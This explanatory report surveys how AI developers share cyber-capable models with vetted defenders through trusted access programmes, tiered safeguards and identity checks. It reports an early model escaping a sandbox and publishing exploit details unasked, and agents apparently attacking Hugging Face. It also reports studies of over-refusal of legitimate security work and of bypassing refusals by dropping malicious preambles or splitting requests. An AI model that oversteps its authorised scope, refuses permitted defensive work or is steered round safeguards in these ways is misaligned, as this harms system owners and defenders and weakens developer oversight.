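# Sharing restricted AI models securely with cyber defenders

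## What it takes to share a restricted AI model with defenders

Sharing a restricted AI model with cyber defenders means giving verified people and organisations abilities that the model's developer withholds from everyone else. These models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. By 2026 the strongest could find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and their developers had begun to block the general public from using much of this ability. Defenders are people and organisations that protect software, networks or infrastructure they own, maintain or have authority to test. They can apply for an exemption from some of the blocks.

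Such an arrangement is usually called a trusted access programme. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced one in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed in April with *Project Glasswing*. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, uses the term "differential access" for the wider strategy of shaping who gets advanced AI capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

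### Why the same ability helps both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never meant it to do, such as hand over private data or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders and attackers both have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it or use it. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone looking for a way into the system. Defenders can also have a use for exploits, since a security team with a long list of suspected flaws may need to trigger one to learn whether it is real. Requests that can serve defence or attack, depending on who makes them and why, are called dual-use requests.

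In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) use four versions of one request to show how defensive work gradually becomes offensive. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors gives an attacker almost nothing, and checking it for common security flaws gives a little. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, the model does the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to search the internet for targets and run the exploits, very little remains for a human to do.

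The wording of a request is a poor guide to who sent it. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files whose names suggested credentials and then clear the logs. All three refused when the request opened with a malicious preamble but complied when the same actions followed a different opening. An attacker only has to leave out the preamble or split the job into small requests that each look harmless.

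Honest users have the opposite problem, because models sometimes refuse to help them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems in a college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them overall and 34.3 percent of those for analysis of malware (software written to do harm). They refused 21.8 percent of prompts that claimed authority with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side, against 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts without those phrases, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent, though a second try at a refused prompt will sometimes succeed by chance.

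Newer models may behave differently, and the count included vague answers as well as outright refusals. But an attacker can still type the same sentence about the blue team, so the developer needs evidence of authority from outside the chat.

Developers block some requests for everyone because one answer to the wrong person can do more harm than many refusals to honest people. Linder and colleagues point out that defensive value adds up across many users, whereas a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Attackers do use commercial models. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models inside the network of a Mexican water utility in January 2026. The models did much of the technical work, but the attempt to reach the utility's control systems failed.

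For Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, Anthropic has published the categories that decide what gets through:

- Prohibited use covers work such as ransomware and the sabotage of physical equipment, which offers attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use covers exploit development, penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) and security assessments of industrial control systems.
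- Low-risk dual use covers activities such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use covers fixing known flaws, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Trusted access programmes mostly concern the high-risk dual-use category. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful uses in this category differ only in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have.

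Campbell and colleagues object that blocking burdens defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can switch to a model without safeguards, while a defender inside an organisation usually cannot. This objection is hard to answer for any task that freely available models already do well. Anthropic concedes much of it in its rule for vulnerability finding, under which Fable 5's safeguards aim to block the discovery only of flaws that other widely available models would miss. A restriction is therefore useful only while the restricted model stays ahead of what anyone can obtain. OpenAI expected in February 2026 that many capable models would soon be widely available, so the programmes are best understood as a way to give defenders time to make repairs.

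### Access, safeguards and identity

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In a trusted access programme, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud host controls, and the defender sends requests over the network and receives answers. The developer can therefore check who the defender is, screen requests, keep records and end access.

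Two kinds of safeguard act on a request, and a user who gets no answer may not know which one blocked it. One is refusal by the model itself, which it learns from examples of requests it should decline. This training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability intact, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Further training (fine-tuning) on harmful material can undo its effect.

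A safeguard classifier is a separate automated system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags or blocks prohibited activity. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Others, called linear probes, are small detectors that read the model's internal activity and take little compute to run. A classifier may estimate the probability that a request is harmful, and the developer decides how high that probability must be before the system intervenes. Anthropic set the boundary for Fable 5 cautiously, with a wide "safety margin" of innocent requests that the classifiers block because they resemble dangerous ones. A block need not end the conversation. WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*, a notice from the water sector's security information body, reports that Anthropic routes certain sensitive requests to an older model instead.

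A developer can relax either safeguard. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes both methods in the company's programme, which it had by then renamed Daybreak. The lower access tier removes the separate screening from a general model, but the model may still refuse requests itself. The higher tier adds a cyber-permissive model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse fewer security requests.

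Identity verification comes before either step. An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and both describe their security work. These checks establish who is applying but reveal much less about what the applicant will do afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people fabricate credentials and change employers, that legitimate organisations contain dishonest insiders, and that manual vetting is hard to do at scale.

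### The parties and what each must protect

The developer must protect the weights and its own ability to detect and stop misuse. The defender's requests also need protection because they may contain source code, network plans and details of a current intrusion, all of which would help a future intruder.

There is often an intermediary between the developer and the defender, such as a cloud host, security vendor or service firm. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that bring the company's cyber models into security products and managed services. Anthropic offers one of its strongest models through its own security product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). An intermediary must protect its customers' data and keep those customers within the developer's limits. Small organisations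 may have no other practical way to use these models. More than 97 percent of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, and many of them have minimal IT or security staff.

The maker of the affected software may have no part in the programme, yet it is usually the only party that can repair the product for everyone. When someone finds a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix, coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to produce one. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it only after a fix is issued or an agreed deadline passes. OpenAI followed this practice when it found a serious flaw in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed it. Makers do not always have the same tools as the finders. Nextgov's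 *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that suppliers of industrial technology complained about their initial exclusion from Project Glasswing.

Governments have public services and national security to protect. The US government works with Anthropic to review every applicant for the company's highest tier. State power can also be a risk. Under the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company can reject an organisation if there is a danger that someone could compel it to give up its access.

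### Five ways sharing can fail

Theft of the weights does the most lasting damage because nobody can recall the stolen copy. The thief can run the model without classifiers, train away its refusals and use it without the developer seeing. Identity checks and account controls have no effect on a stolen copy.

The theft of an approved account is a narrower loss. The thief can do whatever the account's owner could do, under the owner's name, until someone notices and the developer closes the account. A fake login page can capture an ordinary password, so OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key. For the same reason, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication, a login method whose secret a fake page cannot capture, even for its lowest tier from 15 December 2026.

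An approved user may also misuse the access, whether that user is an employee with a grudge, a firm that lied in its application or a tester who goes beyond the contract. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse covers all of these, including dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization", and its rules forbid members from selling or sharing their access. These rules are hard to enforce because each request may look like the work the user was approved to do. A reviewer may need the user's whole history of requests to see a pattern.

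Even if the model stays secure and its users are honest, findings can leak to attackers before the vulnerabilities are fixed. Unfixed findings can accumulate quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had used one of its models to find over 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system, and that work on disclosing and repairing them was still under way. Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes for many of its own unfixed findings. These digital fingerprints let the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Protecting against leaks can conflict with protecting against misuse, because the records that would expose a dishonest user may also describe unfixed vulnerabilities.

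The model may also act beyond its authorised targets. Much security work now goes to agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. An agent testing one system can move on to another even if no one intends harm. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment, a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its operators' intentions, as risks of reduced safeguards. It advises defenders to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to run the work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to sensitive live systems or the open internet. This advice followed an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own agents had likely carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published that August.

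### An invented example: the water utility

In a hypothetical case, a water utility's security team finds an unfamiliar program on an office computer. The program contains commands for a controller, the small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps at the treatment works. The commands seem to rely on a flaw in the controller, which another company makes. The team asks for access to a restricted model to help it work out what the program does and confirm the flaw on a spare controller.

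| Decision | Analysing the malware | Confirming the controller flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | A named employee of a verified utility, or a firm working for it | The same person, with authority to test this device |
| Which model? | A general model may be enough | Possibly a stronger or cyber-permissive model |
| With which safeguards? | Fewer blocks on malware analysis | Permission to trigger the flaw, but no help with damaging equipment |
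| Where does it run? | The model on a developer's or cloud host's computers; the malware on an isolated machine | The same for the model; the spare controller on a bench, with no link to the plant |
| What is logged? | Requests and answers, perhaps with details of the utility's network | The same, plus a description of an unfixed flaw |
| Who learns of the flaw? | Anyone who reads the analysis closely enough to notice it | The controller's maker, and the public after a fix or an agreed deadline |

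Different rules apply to the two tasks. Anthropic lists the malware analysis as benign for Fable 5, although it also warns that classifiers on its public models may interrupt such work. The controller test falls under high-risk dual use. Anthropic's lowest tier, which the company considers suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, covers validating vulnerabilities, while its highest tier covers authorised penetration testing of critical infrastructure. A bench test of one spare unit looks more like validation, but a reviewer could reasonably ask how far the team intends to take the testing.

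The utility owns the device, but the maker wrote its software. OpenAI's rule allows work on systems that a user owns, operates or has explicit authority to test, which seems to cover the spare controller but not a server that the maker runs for its customers. The utility must also decide when to contact the maker, which may be unable to reproduce the result without a comparable model. If a security firm does the work for the utility, its staff will probably know of the flaw before the maker does.

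## Proposals for selective access, 2022 to 2025

### Structured access

AI researchers used to treat the release of a risky model as a question of publication, in which the developer chose which code, weights and methods to share and which to keep secret. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford pointed out that people can use a model without holding a copy of its file. He proposed that developers keep the file and let users send the model requests under set rules, as trusted access programmes now do. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

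He doubted that a developer could get the same result by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. A developer also cannot recall information it has released, and recipients can pass it on. With a hosted model, the developer can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

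Structured access relies on two groups of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For instance, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can vet users and reject anyone who plans to use it for that, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing those rules by altering or copying the model. The developer keeps the weights secret and protects its servers against theft. It also limits how many requests each user can send, because someone with enough of the model's answers can train an imitation on them.

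Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an online interface to users it had approved. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could watch how people used the model and block those who broke the rules. Shevlane also suggested tiers of access for different kinds of user. Most parts of a trusted access programme had therefore been described by 2022, but they were meant to prevent harm, and the proposal did not give cyber defenders priority.

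One objection to structured access is that it gives a great deal of power to the developer, which also has a product to sell. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments tell shops not to sell alcohol to children. He added that open release lets everyone use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on an outside body taking on the job, and until one does, the developer sets the rules.

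### Know-your-customer checks

A developer that restricts a model to certain people has to find out who its users are. Banks already have a similar duty, called "know your customer" (KYC), to identify their clients and watch for suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending this duty to AI. They credit Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) with an earlier call for such checks. In June 2023, Microsoft also promoted a broader version called KY3C, which would require a company to know its cloud, its customers and its content (Microsoft, 2023).

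Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for companies that rent out computing power for training models, and did not address the use of finished models. The scheme would cover only customers that bought enough computing power to train a model on the scale of the largest then in existence. The provider would record the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). It would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing power was for and look for usage that did not match the stated purpose. It would report customers that fit a high-risk profile to the government.

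Egan and Heim saw reasons for caution in the history of banking. Criminals hide behind shell companies, and when banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers began to split their money into smaller sums. Egan and Heim expected some AI customers to divide large training projects in the same way. Someone misusing a restricted cyber model could also spread an attack over several accounts. Rules also achieve little without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

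The customer's purpose is the hardest item to check. A provider can ask for a statement, but it often cannot see what the customer is doing, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to prevent them from seeing it. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider could partly infer the purpose from the amount of computing power and the way the chips are connected. Cyber access has no comparable indicator. It also involves far more people, since a programme for defenders has to vet thousands of applicants to be of much use, whereas the Egan and Heim scheme would at first have covered only a handful of models.

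### Differential access

Earlier proposals focused on keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them. *Asymmetry by Design*, published by IAPS in May 2025, also covers how to get those capabilities to defenders. In it, Shaun Ee and colleagues argue that developers decided on access by considering how someone might misuse a capability, without systematically asking whether important defenders could adopt it safely. They warn of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain strong tools through theft, open models or their own research, while restrictions leave defenders without them.

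The report offers three approaches, which become stricter as a model's cyber capabilities grow. Defenders get some benefit under all of them.

| | Promote Access | Manage Access | Deny by Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Lower-risk abilities, such as those of widely available open models | Medium-risk and some higher-risk abilities | Abilities that could give a small group the power of a state's hackers |
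| Who gets access | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Verified users, in tiers | A select few, or only the developer and governments |
| Identity checks | Basic login | Stricter checks for stronger abilities | Background checks and contractual security commitments |
| Monitoring | Basic usage figures | Usage tracking and selective audits | Real-time monitoring and detailed audit trails |
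| Main drawback | Attackers get the same tools | Complex and slow to administer | Most defenders go without |

The report gives example tiers for Manage Access. Major software makers and security vendors would have the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors, start-ups and security researchers could use the model to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would have a version that blocks dual-use requests.

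To choose among the approaches, a developer first rates the model's capability in several areas and uses the highest score. IAPS takes its scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and supported the work on the report. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a practitioner with several years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state).

The developer also rates defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity covers an organisation's own security and its ability to use AI tools, while criticality measures how much else depends on the organisation. The report gives first priority to highly critical organisations, both "keystone defenders" such as Apple and Microsoft, which are also mature, and "low-maturity critical actors" such as many energy and water companies. Next come "force multipliers", including independent researchers and academics, who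 have the skill to help others but are less critical. They are so numerous and scattered that they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

The whole process has six steps:

1. **Assess the model.** The developer tests what the model can do now, forecasts what it may do later and considers what other people could build on it.
2. **Set a goal.** "Reducing security flaws in open-source software" is too broad. If the aim is to catch flaws while programmers are still writing the code, the likely recipients are those programmers and the firms that make their tools.
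3. **Select defenders.** Candidates need moderately good security, no history of malicious behaviour, a way to oversee their own use of the model and a record of resolving incidents. The developer then ranks them by maturity and criticality.
4. **Choose an approach.** The developer picks one of the three or blends them.
5. **Plan the rollout.** This runs from early testing to the products that other companies build on the model. One suggestion is an agreed 90-day head start in which major software makers could search their own systems for flaws.
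6. **Build the technical controls.** These cover identity, the abilities open to each user and monitoring.

For the last step, the report suggests that an independent body could vet applicants, since the developer may be a competitor of the applicant. A defender with a good reason could ask the developer to lift one particular restriction, which the report calls "conditional capability extension". The developer could also supply a narrower model that has security skills but lacks, for example, dangerous knowledge of biology. The report acknowledges that defenders will not want to share everything a monitor would like to see, and that developers have a commercial incentive to monitor less than their competitors.

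### The water utility under the framework

The hypothetical water utility needs to analyse a suspicious program from an office computer and confirm a flaw on a spare controller. Under the framework, it would probably count as a low-maturity critical actor.

The first job fits easily under **Promote Access**. If widely available models can already take the program apart, the utility should have one, and the main question is whether its staff can use it. Developers and governments could help by supporting the security firms that serve utilities. The framework also suggests that such a utility look for simpler problems before exploits. Misconfiguration was the main problem in all five infrastructure incidents that the report compares. The attackers who struck Israeli water systems in 2020 used remote management pages with weak login protection and didn't need a major software flaw.

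Confirming the flaw requires a proof-of-concept exploit, so this job fits more naturally under Manage Access. The framework puts critical but immature organisations among the first in line for help, yet it strongly recommends giving advanced access only to organisations that meet its baseline security standards. It therefore proposes helping the immature ones through specialist firms, such as those that monitor industrial networks or test them for weaknesses. That is a clear answer for a small utility with no security staff, but this utility has a security team. The report sets no threshold for "moderate" maturity, so someone at the developer must judge whether the team is good enough. The same person must decide where a proof of concept ends, because a working exploit for a common controller is already a large part of an attack on any plant that uses it.

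Under **Deny by Default**, the utility would get no direct access. The developer or a government agency could run the model and pass on the results, for example by telling the controller's maker about the flaw or by staging a mock attack on the utility. The report designs this service mainly for keystone defenders and acknowledges that a developer may have little reason to pay the set-up costs. It does not explain how a single utility would get priority. The utility might also have to open sensitive systems to the tester and receive only redacted lessons in return.

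### What the framework takes for granted

IAPS uses a model's capability as a stand-in for risk because risk depends on who would misuse the model, at what cost and with what effect, which is hard to estimate. But capability is hard to measure too. The report cites an experiment by Turtayev and colleagues in which better prompts and standard software tools raised the score on a set of hacking exercises to 95 percent, from a previous best of 72 percent. A developer that tested less thoroughly could have placed the same model too low on the scale. In IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, Christopher Covino and Shaun Ee ask governments to supply standard datasets and test methods, which would help. Outsiders would still struggle to check the most restricted models, as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out, because a closed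 programme makes results hard to measure.

Vetting has to distinguish defenders from attackers and then keep attackers from gaining the defenders' access. The report warns that the defenders with the most access will be valuable targets. According to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a small group of outsiders reportedly used ordinary techniques to gain access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced it. Better background checks on approved partners would not necessarily have stopped them, because they got in another way.

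The most serious difficulty is that a rival may release a model with the same ability to everyone. The framework's response is to move to Promote Access once open models have caught up, but defenders would have to finish their repairs before then. IAPS notes that fixing a flaw and getting users to install the fix takes weeks or months at best and sometimes years. A 90-day head start might be enough to patch a phone's operating system, but is unlikely to be enough for industrial controllers, many of which are decades old and were never built for frequent updates.

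No developer can set the length of that head start alone, because developers have no control over what their competitors release. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight V4-Pro model in April 2026, when only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. The article says penetration testers were already trying V4-Pro, but this is far from showing that it matched Mythos at finding flaws. Developers can still improve their own tests and vetting with practice.

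### OpenAI's announcement of December 2025

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said it would soon introduce a trusted access programme for cyber defence. Its main evidence of urgency was rising scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

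The steep rise does not measure general progress alone, because the later model specialized in programming. The announcement cited no outside check of the scores, which are also now out of date. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported that by May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 73 percent on expert-level challenges and completed a 32-step attack against a simulated network in three of ten runs. Because the tests differ, the 73 percent does not show a decline from the earlier 76 percent.

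OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A model at that level can either develop working zero-day exploits that break into well-defended systems remotely or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI did not claim that any model had already reached this level, and Reuters' *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported the announcement as a warning about future models.

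OpenAI's plan closely resembled Manage Access, although the announcement did not mention the IAPS framework. OpenAI would give qualifying users and customers working on cyber defence tiered access to stronger capabilities. IAPS had recommended that companies tie such schemes to the capability thresholds in their safety policies, and OpenAI's use of the "High" level came close to this. But the company had not yet decided which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict, and it gave no criteria for choosing defenders. It planned to set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse.

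Because OpenAI did not expect vetting to be enough, it also planned to train models to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitor use across its products and hire outside experts to test its protections from end to end. If it found suspicious activity, the company might block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer the case for enforcement. OpenAI also expected that people might be able to misuse any leading developer's models for cyberattacks, which suggests that its own restrictions could not solve the problem. It launched the programme as a pilot two months later, with admission based on identity and trust, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

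## The first programmes, February to May 2026

### Trusted Access for Cyber at launch

OpenAI opened its pilot on 5 February 2026 together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long programming tasks and the first that the company treated as "High" in cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, according to its report on the model's tests and safeguards, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

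The new safeguards applied to everyone who used the model, whether or not they worked in security. Following its December plan, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills, for work that the classifiers flagged, according to the company's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers.

These checks could affect a whole account. A programmer whose ordinary work resembled hacking could be switched from GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model, and could regain access by joining the trusted access programme. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool showed an on-screen notice of the switch, so some users may have received the weaker model's answers without realising it. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect a very small share of traffic and planned to judge single requests instead of accounts in most cases.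 It hoped that very few people would need to join the programme.

Defenders could seek access in three ways. Individuals could verify their identity on an OpenAI web page. The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that this involved a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. A business could ask its OpenAI representative to turn on access for a whole team, so employees did not have to apply individually. Researchers and security teams that needed a more capable or more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

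Approved members still could not use the models to copy data out of systems without permission, create or spread malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for its models for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) included Socket and Semgrep, which check the outside components that programmers build into their software, and the vulnerability research firms Calif and Trail of Bits.

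### Relaxed classifiers and permissive models

On 14 April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a cyber-permissive version of GPT-5.4, for members of the highest tiers. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model also had new skills, including the reverse engineering of binaries. A binary is the form of a program that a computer runs. Customers often receive only the binary, because makers of commercial software tend to keep the readable source code to themselves. A model that can analyse binaries lets defenders look for malware and flaws in software without needing the source code.

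Willison found the announcement hard to follow, partly because one programme now offered two kinds of access. Everyone it approved got existing models with fewer interruptions from the safeguards. GPT-5.4-Cyber went only to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and existing members who wanted it had to give OpenAI further proof that they were defenders. OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models for customers whose use it could not see.

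OpenAI drew the line more clearly on 7 May, when it previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards was for general use.
- GPT-5.5 with trusted access was the same model, but its classifiers blocked fewer requests from approved users. OpenAI recommended it for most defensive work, including code review, malware analysis and checking that a fix works.
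- GPT-5.5-Cyber was a separate model that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive. It was for specialised jobs such as penetration testing and red teaming, in which a team plays the part of an attacker.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React Server Components, a set of tools for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on a website's server. When a user asked for a working exploit, standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to use the flaw to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to look for weak points at the website's address, try the exploit and record the results, then tested the program on the local demonstration server.

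The request in this example did not include proof of who owned the website. OpenAI says its safeguards still block exploitation of other people's systems, credential theft and malware deployment. But once a model will write an attack on a live target, much of the protection has to come from outside the conversation. OpenAI paired GPT-5.5-Cyber with stronger identity checks, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse.

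A developer can relax a classifier for an account, and later reverse the change, without altering the model. A permissive model can help where the general model would refuse even without a classifier, but it gives the developer another set of weights to protect, and anyone who stole them would have less refusal training to remove.

GPT-5.5-Cyber allowed defenders to do more than GPT-5.5 did, but OpenAI said it did not intend the first preview to be much more capable and did not expect it to do better on every test. The range of tasks reserved for the cyber models also changed quickly. In April, OpenAI had presented binary reverse engineering as a feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber, but by May approved users of the general model could do it too.

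### Project Glasswing at launch

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, a week before GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared. Its members received Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not plan to release publicly. The company attributed the model's cyber abilities to its skill in programming and reasoning. Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write exploits for them with little or no human guidance.

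Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model names these abilities as the main reason for withholding it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for severe AI risks, did not require the restriction, whereas OpenAI's new safeguards followed from a level in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic made a separate judgement about one model, and its policy gave outsiders no test for when the restriction should end. The company said that before lifting the restriction it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model.

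Anthropic had eleven launch partners:

- Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which run cloud services or make widely used software.
- Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, which make chips or network equipment.
- The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.
- The bank JPMorganChase.
- The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software.

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic expected the launch partners to look for vulnerabilities, test binaries without seeing the source code, secure computers and other devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests. The terms limited the model to cybersecurity work.

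Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Members could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners were also distributors. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, whose maintainers often have to repair flaws that others find.

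According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used classifiers to monitor its partners' exchanges with the model. The classifiers were probes for prohibited use, high-risk dual use and ordinary dual use, which included looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose not to block flagged exchanges, even for prohibited use, because the release was small and targeted. In models for the general public, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual use too.

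This arrangement suited the work because a partner testing its own browser would need exploits, and a classifier strict enough to stop an attacker would also have stopped the partner. But an alarm could lead to an investigation without preventing the answer that triggered it, so Anthropic was relying on its choice of partners and on a quick response to misuse.

Vetting also cannot prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. During testing, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic says all the severe incidents of this kind involved versions that had not yet received some of its most effective training.

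### The designs side by side

| | Trusted Access for Cyber, February to May | Project Glasswing, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | Individuals, businesses and security teams | Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme; Anthropic announced no general application route |
| Who chooses? | Identity checks do much of the work in the lower tier; OpenAI selects users of its permissive models | Anthropic |
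| What do members get? | Fewer classifier blocks on a public model or, for a smaller group, a permissive model | An unreleased model with no classifier blocks |
| How does the developer catch misuse? | Refusals, classifiers that still block some requests, and monitoring | Classifiers that raise alarms without blocking |
| How many does it serve? | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's April expansion plan | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |

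The designs were more alike at the highest level of access than at the lowest. OpenAI also hand-picked the users of its most permissive models, and it sought out many of the same companies. On 16 April it named 17 organisations that had signed up to its programme, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, which were all Glasswing launch partners.

The difference would have mattered much more to the hypothetical water utility. In May, a member of its security team could have verified their identity with OpenAI and used GPT-5.5 to reverse-engineer the suspicious program. Confirming the controller flaw might have required GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose preview was meant for defenders of critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would still have had to accept the utility. Glasswing offered the utility no obvious way to use Mythos Preview. The utility might have benefited when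 a Glasswing partner fixed software it used, but that would not have helped with the controller if its maker was outside the project.

### Wide access or a head start

OpenAI argued that clear, objective criteria should determine access. It wanted to rely on identity verification and know-your-customer checks, automate them over time and serve legitimate defenders "large and small". It said it was neither practical nor appropriate for anyone to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also argued that the risk of a cyber model depends partly on who uses it and how, so better information about users should allow wider access.

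*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the action plan OpenAI released on 29 April, repeated the company's forecast that such models would soon be widely available. OpenAI pointed out that techniques spread and open-source alternatives improve. On this view, a restriction that keeps out most defenders wastes time they could use to prepare.

Anthropic also expected the abilities to spread soon, but it concluded that the makers of the most important software should have them first. *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company's short guide to the project, described this as giving defenders a "head start". The partners maintain a very large share of the systems that attackers can target. If Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected. A small group is also easier to monitor, and passing an identity check is not enough to get access to the most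 capable model.

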